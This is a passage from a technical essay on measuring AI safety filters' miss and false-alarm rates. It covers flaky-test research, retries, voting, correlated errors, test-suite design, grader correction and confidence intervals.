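In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) used the data from *FlakeFlagger* to check which flaky tests failed in the same runs. They measured the overlap between each pair of tests by dividing the number of runs in which both failed by the number in which at least one failed. If one test failed in three runs and another failed in those same three and two more, the overlap is 3/5. They then grouped the tests with high overlap. About 75% of the flaky tests belonged to a group, and the average group had 13.5 tests. The main causes of the shared failures were intermittent network problems and unreliable outside services.

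A filter's misses could coincide for similar reasons. If the product allows a request whenever the filter takes too long to answer, an hour of slow service would produce misses on many unrelated inputs. In an extreme case, a filter might block all 100 test inputs in 95% of sessions and none in the other 5%. It would block 95% of inputs on average, but the rate in any single session would be either 100% or 0%. A confidence interval that treats the 100 results as independent would be badly wrong.

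Testers can look for such patterns if they record the time of each run, the server that handled it, and whether the filter returned a verdict. Misses that occur in groups are also easier to fix, since correcting one cause may remove many of them.

### Meta's flakiness score

*Probabilistic Flakiness* describes how Facebook (now Meta) stopped sorting tests into flaky and reliable ones. Its engineers had looked for large tests that never behaved inconsistently and found none. They concluded that every test is flaky to some degree and that it is useful to measure how flaky each one is.

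Their statistical model gives each test two parameters. The first, p_b, is the probability of a bad state, in which a fault in the code or an outside service makes the test fail. The second, p_f, is the flakiness score, the probability that the test fails in a good state. If the system retries each failed test once, and the state stays the same between the two attempts, the test can pass the first time, fail and then pass, or fail twice.

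| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Passes the first time | (1 − p_b)(1 − p_f) |
| Fails, then passes | (1 − p_b) p_f (1 − p_f) |
| Fails twice | p_b + (1 − p_b) p_f² |

The parameters can be worked out from the test's history. Suppose a test was run on 1,000 occasions. It passed the first time on 900, failed and then passed on 45, and failed twice on 55. Dividing the second probability in the table by the first gives p_f, which is about 45/900, or 5%. The first row then gives a p_b of about 5.3%. Nearly all the double failures therefore came from real faults rather than flakiness.

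Facebook's system uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible values for the two parameters and gives more weight to those that make the observed test results more likely. This produces a probability distribution for each parameter, and a wide distribution means there are too few results to judge. The system uses results from developers' normal work, so it needs no extra runs.

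The premise that every test is somewhat flaky fits filters well, because it replaces a yes-or-no question with a rate, like the block probability p(x). For a harmful input that the filter usually blocks, p_f roughly corresponds to the rate of occasional misses, and p_b to the probability that something, such as a faulty update, makes the filter allow the input every time. But if an update lowers the block probability from 0.95 to 0.7, the model would count the extra misses as flakiness, even though the filter has become worse.

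Facebook's model also treats passes and failures differently, because the company's engineers trust a pass but see a failure as a reason to try again. The model counts a failure as flaky if the test could have passed on a retry. At Facebook, p_f measures a defect in the test that engineers should reduce or work around, but for a filter it measures how often harmful requests get through.

Facebook also compares each test with the simplest possible test in the same framework, to see how much flakiness comes from the framework itself. For some frameworks that test a product end to end, that flakiness reaches 10%. This practice transfers more directly to filters. A filter's developer could submit a plainly harmless sentence many times and count how often the testing system returns an error instead of a verdict.

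### Repeated sampling in machine learning projects

Tests in machine learning projects are closer to tests of filters, because the program is often random. Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, examined 75 reports and fixes of flaky tests in 20 such projects and attributed 45 to randomness in the algorithms. A typical test trains a small model and checks that its accuracy is above a bound. Developers most commonly fixed flaky tests by loosening the bound.

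The same paper presents FLASH, a tool that estimates how often such a test will fail. It runs the test 30 times with different random seeds and records the value that the test compares with the bound, such as the accuracy. It then checks whether the average of the first 10% of the values is close to the average of the last 50%. If not, it adds runs in batches of ten, up to about 500. It then fits a distribution to the values and calculates the probability that a value falls on the wrong side of the bound. FLASH found 11 previously unknown flaky tests in the 20 projects.

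Recording numbers rather than passes and failures gives more information per run. If a filter blocks at scores above 0.5 and an input scores 0.51, 0.58 and 0.53 on three runs, all three verdicts are "block", but the scores show that a miss is quite likely. This works only if the scores vary gradually between runs, which again rules out reasoning filters like Na's.

FLEX, a later tool, chooses the bound itself. Dutta, Shi and Misailovic (2021), in *FLEX*, used a method that hydrologists apply to extreme floods. It takes only the values above some high cut-off T and fits a curve to them:

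P(X > x | X > T) = [1 + ξ(x − T)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ controls how quickly larger values become rare. FLEX then sets the bound at a value that the result will exceed only a small share of the time, such as 0.1%. In one project, a test that required an error measure to stay below 0.1 failed on 17 of 500 runs. From 100 runs, FLEX estimated that a bound of 0.2 would let the test pass 99.9% of the time, and a million further runs confirmed the estimate. FLEX proposed fixes for 28 of 35 flaky tests.

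FLEX assumes that the program is correct and only the test needs repair, but a developer testing a filter is trying to find out whether the filter works well enough. If a filter's pass rate on a set of harmful inputs ranged from 80% to 90% between test sessions, FLEX would recommend a bound slightly below 80%, whether or not that is safe enough. Such a bound could help a developer notice unusual results from a filter whose normal performance is already acceptable, but it can't show that the performance is acceptable.

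### Retries and quarantine

Ziftci and Cavalcanti report in *De-Flake Your Tests* that Google's testing system lets developers label a test as flaky, then runs it several times and counts it as passed if at least one run passes. This is reasonable for most software because the developer wants to know whether the latest change broke something, and broken code usually fails every time. Lam and colleagues found that five reruns were enough for about 88% of their flaky tests to pass at least once, so they recommend at most five reruns rather than the ten Google has used.

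When a filter fails on one run of a test, that failure may be the very harm the filter is meant to prevent. Suppose a filter blocks a dangerous request on 60% of runs. If testers run the request up to three times and count any block as a pass, the test passes 93.6% of the time (1 − 0.4³), although the product would let 40% of such requests through.

FLEX includes a formula for the number of times to run a flaky test, and applying it to safety filters shows how misleading retries can be. If a test fails with probability f, and the developer wants at least one pass with probability C, the number of runs is log(1 − C)/log f, rounded up. With f = 0.4 and C = 0.999, this gives eight runs. If one pass in eight runs is enough, a filter that misses a request 40% of the time would therefore pass the test on that request 99.9% of the time.

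Retries hide false alarms in the same way. A harmless request that the filter blocks on 40% of runs would pass 93.6% of the time in a test that needs only one of three runs to pass. Retrying makes sense when a run produces no verdict, for example because the connection failed, but only if the product would also retry.

Some teams move flaky tests into a separate suite and treat its results as optional. Ziftci and Cavalcanti warn that tests that fail every time can go unnoticed there among the flaky ones. Setting aside a safety filter's flaky tests in this way would remove the borderline inputs from its main results. Suppose a filter always blocks 90 of 100 harmful inputs and blocks each of the other ten on 60% of runs. Its average block rate is 96%. If the team sets the ten unstable inputs aside, the reported rate rises to 100% even though the filter is no safer.

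### Any, majority and all

Testers can run a filter three times on the same input and count the result as a block if any run blocks, if at least two do, or only if all three do. If the runs are independent and each blocks with probability p, the probabilities of counting a block are 1 − (1 − p)³, 3p² − 2p³ and p³, respectively.

| Block probability on one run | Any run blocks | At least two block | All three block |
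|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.0% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 0.40 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.60 | 93.6% | 64.8% | 21.6% |
| 0.95 | 99.99% | 99.3% | 85.7% |

If the product runs the filter only once, these are different ways of scoring the same filter. For the harmful input with p = 0.6, the score could be 93.6%, 64.8% or 21.6% depending on the rule, but the miss rate is 40% in every case. The "all" rule at least has a practical use, because it measures how often the filter would stop someone who tries three times. The simplest approach is to report the share of runs with the correct verdict, from which readers can estimate the other scores.

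If the product itself runs the filter three times on each request, the rule "block if any run blocks" reduces misses on this input from 40% to 6.4%. It also causes more false alarms. If every harmless request has a 1% chance of being blocked on each run, the false-alarm rate rises to about 3%. Computation nearly triples for ordinary traffic, because the product can stop early only when a run blocks.

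The effect of the "any" rule depends on how the errors are spread over the inputs. If the 1% consists of a few harmless requests that the filter always blocks, extra runs add no false alarms. Extra runs also catch no more harmful requests if the filter always allows the ones it misses. At temperature zero, three runs in quick succession may all produce the same verdict.

If a product combines three runs of its filter into one verdict, a test should treat that verdict as one run. Testers who then accept any pass out of three tries are combining runs a second time.

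### When majority voting helps

For three runs, the majority's block probability minus that of a single run is

3p² − 2p³ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Majority voting raises the probability p that the filter blocks an input only if p is between one half and 1. It therefore reduces misses on harmful inputs that the filter blocks more often than not, and increases them on the others. With seven runs, a block probability of 0.6 becomes 0.71, and 0.4 becomes 0.29. As the number of runs grows, the verdict on each input gets closer to being always right or always wrong, much as it does when developers lower the temperature.

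In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built an LLM detector for deceptive proposals in online organizations whose members vote on changes to shared software. It compares the description that members read with what the code would do. On 144 proposals, a single run caught 93.2% of the deceptive ones, and a majority vote of three runs caught 97.7%. Majorities of five and seven caught no more, while the cost per proposal rose from $0.048 with three runs to $0.112 with seven. Voting didn't increase false alarms, and the share of flagged proposals that were actually deceptive was 71.9% with one run and 74.1% with three.

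*SafeLawBench* (2025) reports that majority voting improved the average accuracy of 18 of 20 models on safety questions. All 18 had average accuracy above 49%. Models that varied little between runs gained little, and one model with low accuracy and high variation got slightly worse. Even a model with average accuracy above one half can be wrong most of the time on some questions, and voting doesn't help on those.

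Voting also helps a filter less than it helps a model that chooses between many answers. If a model gives the right answer on 40% of runs and each of three wrong answers on 20%, the right answer will usually win the vote. A filter has only two possible verdicts, so if it is right on 40% of runs, it gives the same wrong verdict on the other 60%, and that verdict will usually win.

### Errors that every run shares

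Even when many answers are possible, a model's wrong answers often match. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had eight models answer each of 1,171 maths, science and general knowledge problems eight times. Two of the models could run with or without written reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model used reasoning. On one set of science questions, the probability rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. When fewer than half of the eight answers were right, voting still picked the right one about 10% of the time for reasoning models and 14% for the others. Voting can't do this for a filter with only two possible verdicts, because when fewer than half of its verdicts are right, the wrong verdict has the majority.

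Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers the model seemed more confident in. None of 280 combinations of method, model and problem set did significantly better than a plain majority vote. The paper also cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025) in which a model gave the same wrong answer 15 times out of 15. A method that looks for disagreement between answers did slightly worse than chance at detecting these errors. Similarly, if a filter allows a harmful input on every run, repeated runs alone can't reveal the mistake.

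Combining different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures the same problem in LLM judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the group provides about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was 0.56 among the most accurate judges, even though they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate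 models, and among models from the same developer.

A second filter helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25% of those requests. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both miss 5%, and the second filter adds cost without catching anything more. A developer considering a second filter needs to run both on the same inputs and count how often both miss.

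## What should the test suite contain, and who decides whether a verdict is right?

A test suite for a safety filter is a collection of inputs, usually each labeled with the right verdict. The measured miss and false-alarm rates depend heavily on which inputs the testers choose, and also on who decides whether a verdict is right. When misses are rare, mistakes in that judgment can outnumber them.

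### Five groups of inputs

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clearly harmful inputs, by category and severity | The miss rate for each kind of harm |
| Borderline inputs | Where the filter draws the line, and how unstable it is there |
| Harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones | False alarms where they are most likely |
| A random sample of real traffic | The false-alarm rate in ordinary use |
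| Past failures | Whether old mistakes have come back |

The right verdict on an input can depend on the product's settings. Microsoft's filter for AI models on its Azure cloud service rates text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers choose the level at which blocking starts, separately for each category and for requests and replies. A customer who blocks only medium and high still needs test inputs at the low level, where the right verdict is "allow".

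The test suite should also include disguised harmful inputs. Kumar and colleagues used direct, paraphrased and encoded requests, along with texts meant to make the system ignore its instructions. They also buried harmful instructions deep in long texts, because many filters process only a limited amount, such as 4,096 tokens.

The harmless lookalikes were prompts about subjects such as medicine and law that contain alarming words. Microsoft's documentation has a simpler example of a safe text in the violence category: "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!"

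A random sample of traffic is the only part of the test suite that directly shows how the filter treats ordinary users, but it contains few harmful inputs. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 has about ten. The sample can measure false alarms well, but ten harmful inputs are far too few to measure misses reliably, so testers have to collect harmful inputs separately.

The last group grows over time. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, proposes turning every failure that reaches users into a permanent test. OpenAI similarly checks a new model against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from earlier rounds of testing, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

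Random verdicts make past failures misleading, though. Suppose a filter blocks each of 1,000 harmful inputs with probability 0.9. If the team runs each input once, the filter will miss about 100. If the team saves those 100 inputs and reruns them through the unchanged filter, the filter will block about 90, and the team may think it has fixed something. To avoid this, the team can run each failed input several more times before saving it, and store the estimated block probability with the text.

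Developers may also train the filter on its past failures, and good results on those failures are then weak evidence of how it handles similar inputs. OpenAI dealt with this in a fixed set of attacks on Astra by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that had supplied no training data.

### Why one average is misleading

Suppose a filter blocks 20% of harmless lookalikes and 0.5% of other harmless requests, and lookalikes make up 2% of harmless traffic. The false-alarm rate in use is then 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or about 0.9%. The same filter would have a false-alarm rate of 10.25% if testers chose equal numbers of the two kinds for the suite, and 2.45% if they chose 10% lookalikes.

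A filter's error rate in use is the sum of w × r over all groups of inputs, where the weight w is a group's share of real traffic and r is the filter's error rate on that group. If testers report r for each group, readers can apply their own weights. This works only if the test inputs in each group resemble the real ones, and nobody knows the right weights for attacks that haven't been invented yet.

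OpenAI took some of its tests for Astra from real conversations, but chose ones that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a suite can still show progress, but the choice of cases puts the older models at a disadvantage. On the fixed set of attacks, two earlier models refused less often than Astra. OpenAI says this is expected because the attackers designed the prompts to break earlier models. Part of Astra's lead may therefore come from how OpenAI obtained the prompts.

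### Matching the product

A measured rate applies only to the configuration tested, so the test should use the product's model version, instructions, temperature, threshold and number format. It should also run on the same servers under realistic traffic, because batching can change verdicts even at temperature zero.

The text around a request can also change the verdict. Many products look up documents related to a request and add them to it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed the verdict on 10.9% of requests on average, and on 3% to 24% depending on the filter. On average, 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Attaching a single passage produced most of the effect.

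The comparison ran the filters at temperature zero and treats them as deterministic, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Such variation probably can't explain a rate of 24%. Consistency also depended on whether a filter was checking requests or replies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the second most consistent of the five on requests and the least consistent on replies.

Different cloud providers can also run the same model differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a provider may run a model at lower numerical precision or set up its input template incorrectly. It advises evaluators to compare a few early results with published scores. The guidance covers tests of models' capabilities, not of safeguards, but this advice applies equally well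 to filters.

For each run, the guidance recommends keeping the full input and output, the grader's logs, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, and all settings. Each log should also state whether the run was for debugging, development or the final results. A filter's log also needs the time, the server, whether the filter returned a verdict, and the score if it gives one. Without these records, a tester who sees the miss rate rise from 2% to 4% can't tell whether the cause was chance or a changed setting. Even careful developers can misconfigure a test, as OpenAI did with a set of health questions, and it had to correct Astra's scores 19 days after publishing them.

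The final figures should come from inputs that the developers didn't use to adjust the filter's instructions or threshold. Otherwise the threshold will partly fit the quirks of the test inputs, and the filter will look better than it is.

### Timeouts and unreadable outputs

Sometimes the filter takes too long to answer, or returns something that the product's software can't interpret as a verdict. The product must still allow or block the text, and the test should count whichever it does. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The response carries the standard success code and puts the error message in a separate field, so a test program that checks only the code won't detect that filtering failed.

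Suppose 1,000 runs on harmful inputs produce 940 blocks, 30 allows and 30 timeouts.

| Treatment of the timeouts | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| The tester leaves them out | 3.1% |
| The product blocks after a timeout | 3.0% |
| The product allows after a timeout | 6.0% |

If the product allows requests when the filter times out, excluding timeouts from the results hides half the misses. If it blocks them, timeouts on harmless requests are false alarms. Testers should also report how often the filter returns no verdict, because a slow server and a poor classifier need different fixes. Timeouts are more worrying if they happen more often on long or complicated inputs, since an attacker can choose to send those.

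Whether an output is readable depends on the parser as well as the model. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as graders and dropped those that produced a valid structured answer less than 90% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and added stray spaces, so they made their parser more tolerant instead of dropping the model. That is reasonable in a study of graders, but a test of a filter should use exactly the same parser as the product, because a more tolerant one would count verdicts that the product can't read.

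Unlike a missing verdict, a missing grade doesn't affect a user, and the tester can run the grader again. Leaving out ungraded replies is harmless if they are few and random. Larsen excluded fewer than 0.1% of responses because they had no grade. But grades may not go missing at random. Biskupski and Kleber had to exclude three OpenAI models as graders because content filters blocked inputs that looked harmful or illegal. If a grader fails mostly on the worst replies, leaving those out makes the system look safer than it is.

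### When a test needs a grader

A test of the filter alone needs no grader if every input has a label, because the test program can compare each verdict with its label. People can then disagree only about whether the label is right.

Testing the whole product is harder than testing the filter alone. A harmful request may get past the filter and still do no harm, because the main model refuses it or a second filter blocks the reply. The main model writes a new reply on each run, so nobody can label the replies in advance. A person or a model has to read each one and decide whether it is harmful.

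The choice of grader can change the result considerably. Larsen had two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, grade the same 35,005 responses to harmful prompts. They agreed on 89.1%, but the Llama model labeled 5.6% of the responses as full compliance with the request, while Claude labeled 8.3% that way. The Llama model labeled 940 responses as refusals that Claude labeled as full compliance. Without human labels, the data can't show which grader was more accurate.

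### A wrong filter or an unclear policy

When the filter's verdict differs from the label, the filter may be wrong, or the policy may not clearly settle the case. The policy may be unclear for Larsen's prompts about copyrighted material, the least stable category in the study. The model fully complied with these prompts 45.9% of the time. Given one request for a copyrighted passage 20 times, it refused 10 times, partly complied 7 times and fully complied 3 times. Larsen suggests that the model is uncertain whether reproducing such material counts as harm. People might well disagree too, since the answer could depend on the passage's length and the work's age.

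A filter's verdicts can vary even on a request that everyone would call harmful, so variation alone doesn't prove that the policy is unclear. To find out whether it is, testers can have at least two people label each input independently, using only the written policy. If the labelers agree with each other but not with the filter, the filter is wrong. If they disagree with each other, the policy needs a clearer rule, and retraining the filter on one person's opinion would only hide the problem. Only one person labeled Biskupski and Kleber's 534 test cases, so this comparison wasn't possible.

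The disputed inputs belong in a separate group until someone clarifies the policy. The team can report how often the filter blocks them without counting either verdict as a mistake. It should use the human labels to decide which inputs are disputed before it sees the filter's verdicts. Otherwise, it will be tempted to excuse the filter's misses by calling those inputs ambiguous.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

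In a test of the whole product, a model can grade the final replies. A miss is an outcome in which a harmful reply reaches the user. The grader's sensitivity is the share of misses it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outcomes it leaves unflagged. Testers estimate both by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample called a calibration set.

The grader flags some real misses and some acceptable outcomes, so

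observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for LLM graders. If the observed rate is 2%, the sensitivity is 0.90 and the specificity is 0.99, the true rate is 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%. About 112 of 10,000 outcomes would then be real misses. The grader would flag 101 of them, along with 99 acceptable outcomes, so nearly half its flags would be wrong.

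Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. This grader overstates the miss rate when the true rate is below about 9% and understates it above that. For a filter with few misses, specificity matters most:

| Specificity | Corrected miss rate when the observed rate is 2% |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.2% |
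| 0.995 | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 1.1% |
| 0.985 | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 0% |

Below 0.98 the formula gives a negative number, because the grader's false flags alone would more than account for the observed rate.

The calibration set therefore has to be large. Lee and colleagues build their confidence interval from a standard error of

√[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − m)² × sp(1 − sp)/n₀ + m² × se(1 − se)/n₁] / (se + sp − 1),

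with some small-sample adjustments. Here r is the observed rate over n outcomes, m is the corrected rate, se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and people have labelled n₀ acceptable outcomes and n₁ misses. For 10,000 graded outcomes, 1,000 labelled acceptable ones and 100 labelled misses, the unadjusted 95% interval around 1.1% runs from about 0.4% to 1.9%. Unlimited grading by the model would shrink it only to about 0.4% to 1.8%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity.

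Having a person read everything the grader flagged is often easier. In the example, that person would read 200 outcomes and discard the 99 false flags. The estimate then no longer depends on the grader's specificity, and dividing the remaining 101 by the sensitivity of 0.90 again gives 112 misses.

Testers can collect misses on purpose for the calibration set, since it can have a larger share of them than the test. But the formula assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a calibration for another model depends on this assumption, and that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's similarity judgments on 65,704 pairs. The specificity was 91/94, or 0.968, which may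 be adequate for a common outcome, but a grader with the same specificity would flag about 3% of outcomes as misses even if a filter never missed anything.

No formula can recover failures that the grader never detects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader in a commercial product that detected only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. The measured failure rate for one batch was 0%, but the paper argues that without human labels, such a result doesn't limit how high the true rate could be. If testers knew that the grader caught 20% of every kind of failure, zero flags in 1,000 outcomes would suggest a true rate below about 1.5%. But a grader that misses whole patterns doesn't catch 20% of every kind, so people also need to read a random sample of the outcomes it didn't flag.

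### Consistent graders can still be wrong

Like a filter, a grader can give the same wrong verdict on every run. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models that compared pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B scored highest of the 16 models tested for agreement between repeated runs, at 0.992 out of 1. Yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, where an unbiased grader would have chosen it 50%. On questions with objectively correct answers, it picked the right one 64.5% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%.

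A grader that sees only one reply can't have this bias, but it could mistake a polite tone for a refusal just as consistently.

Raw agreement with people can mislead as well. If 98% of outcomes are acceptable, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 98% of the time. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

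A grader that never flags anything has a kappa of 0. Qwen 3 8B had a kappa of 0.289 on the objective questions. For a safety test, sensitivity and specificity are more useful than kappa, because they show which kind of mistake the grader makes and the correction formula requires both.

A grader's accuracy on one task is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models at matching people's preferences and 20th on the objective questions. Even on the same task, the share of flags that are right depends on how common misses are. With similar numbers of harmful and harmless cases, as Biskupski and Kleber used, about 99% of the flags from a grader with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.99 would be right. In the earlier example, where about 1% of outcomes were misses, about 50% of the same grader's flags were right.

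## How many inputs and how many repeats does a test need?

To measure a filter's average pass rate, a tester should spend most runs on different inputs, because repeating a few inputs mainly shows how the filter treats those few. Repeats are useful for finding inputs that get varying verdicts and for setting an upper bound on the miss rate for a particular input. Showing that a miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

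### Two sources of variation

Suppose a tester picks m harmful inputs at random from those a product might receive and runs each one r times. The measured pass rate depends on which inputs the tester happened to pick and which verdicts the filter happened to give.

Let B be the variance of the block probability p(x) between inputs, and let W be the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is the variance of a single verdict around p(x). The share of blocks in r independent runs on one input varies around p(x) with a variance of p(x)(1 − p(x))/r. Averaged over all inputs, this is W/r. A randomly picked input also brings the variance of p(x) itself, so its total variance is B + W/r. The average over m inputs has 1/m of that:

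variance of the pass rate = B/m + W/(mr).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true rate. Adding inputs shrinks both terms of the variance, while adding repeats shrinks only the W term.

As an example, take a filter that always blocks 93.1% of harmful inputs, never blocks 3.1%, and blocks the remaining 3.8% on half of all runs. Its average pass rate is 95%, B is 0.038 and W is 0.0095. A tester can divide 1,000 runs in several ways:

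| Inputs | Runs of each | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 4.4 |

For filter A from the first section, which blocks every input with probability 0.95, B is zero and all four plans give a standard error of 0.7 points. For filter B, which always gives the same verdict on the same input, W is zero and a second run adds no information. One run per input is therefore best or tied for best for measuring the average, for any filter. It also makes the standard error easy to calculate, because the tester doesn't need to know B and W separately. Their sum always equals P(1 − P), where P is the average pass rate, so the standard error with one run per input is √(P(1 − P)/m).

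### What repeats can improve

To learn B and W, a tester needs at least two runs of each input. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the standard estimates. If q is the share of blocks in r runs on one input, then

W ≈ the average of q(1 − q) × r/(r − 1),

B ≈ the variance of q between inputs − W/r.

With two runs per input, W is half the share of inputs whose two verdicts differ. For the filter that reads text and images, Na measured disagreement rates of 2.5% on text and 7.8% on images, which correspond to a W of about 0.013 and 0.039.

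Even unlimited repeats can't reduce the variance below B/m, so they divide the variance of single runs by at most 1 + W/B. Zhou and colleagues measured this factor for language models solving 99 programming problems five times each. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model either passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so repeats added little. These models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and W would probably be larger at a higher temperature. For the example filter, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 11%.

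Repeats are more worthwhile when inputs are expensive. If collecting and labelling an input costs c times as much as one run, √(cW/B) runs per input give the most precision for the money. For the example filter, c = 100 gives five runs. Getting this number somewhat wrong makes little difference, since five runs per input narrow the interval by only 8% more than one run would.

Some filters need no repeats for this purpose. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reading the probability a model gives to its answer instead of drawing the answer many times. If a filter draws the word "safe" or "unsafe" at random, the tester can read the block probability p(x) from a single run, which removes the W term. This doesn't work for a filter that reasons before giving its verdict. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier. If block probabilities were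 spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero would turn each into 0 or 1 and triple the variance between inputs, from 1/12 to 1/4.

### Rerunning the whole suite

A common check is to run the same suite several times and report how much the total changes. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a guard model's standard deviation stayed below 0.6 percentage points across three repeats, with the server restarted before each. This check leaves out the variation from the choice of questions, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out. With 100 inputs, the example filter's total would typically move by about 1 point between reruns, but by about 2 points with a new set of inputs.

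In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the main judge ranked ten models, and the set of top models was the same in all ten reruns. But when the analysis accounted for the choice of prompts, four to six of the nine pairs of adjacent models were too close to separate, a problem that even a perfectly consistent judge would have had.

B matters only when the results are meant to apply to inputs outside the test set. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, on the wider population of similar questions. For a fixed set, the variance is only W/(mr), and repeats are the only way to reduce it. Most testers want to know about requests they haven't seen, though some products do have a fixed list, such as 50 exact requests that the filter must never allow. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all 495 runs of a model as independent gives an interval about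 half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

Repeats are more valuable when a developer compares two versions of a filter on the same inputs, because hard inputs are usually hard for both and much of the variation between inputs cancels out. Some errors don't shrink with more inputs or repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes errors from the choice of temperature and scoring method among these. Testers can learn the effect of these choices only by trying other settings.

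### Inputs that come from the same source

The formula assumes the tester picked the inputs independently. But many test suites contain families of related inputs, such as one jailbreak applied to 50 harmful questions. If the filter detects the jailbreak, it will probably block most of the 50 prompts.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a model's score varies when test problems share templates. The test used school maths problems, and those made from the same template differed only in details such as names and numbers. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. The ordinary 95% confidence interval was about as wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

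The usual correction is the design effect. If families have k members each, and the correlation between results within a family is ρ, the variance is larger than for independent inputs by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ.

With 25 rewordings of each request and a modest ρ of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so 1,000 inputs give about as much information as 294 independent ones. Repeated runs are an extreme case in which every member of the family is the same text. The example filter has a ρ of B/(B + W), or 0.8, so ten runs on each of 100 inputs give about as much information as one run on each of 122 separate inputs.

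A tester with few families can't estimate ρ well from the suite itself. Qiu estimated it from separate pilot data and used it to widen the intervals, which then contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. Intervals made by resampling whole templates from the test's own ten contained it only 85% of the time. A filter's developer could likewise estimate ρ from earlier tests. It may be small, as it was among programming tasks from the same software project, where the typical ρ was about 0.03.

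### Confidence intervals for few misses

The simplest 95% confidence interval for a miss rate is q ± 1.96√(q(1 − q)/n), where q is now the share of misses in n independent runs. It fails when misses are rare. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that its width is zero when there are no misses, as if the miss rate were known to be exactly zero.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, its ends are

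[q + z²/(2n) ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. The upper end of a 95% interval is the miss rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of getting the observed number of misses or fewer. The lower end is the miss rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of getting that number or more.

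| Misses in 200 runs | Simple interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 2 | −0.4% to 2.4% | 0.3% to 3.6% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
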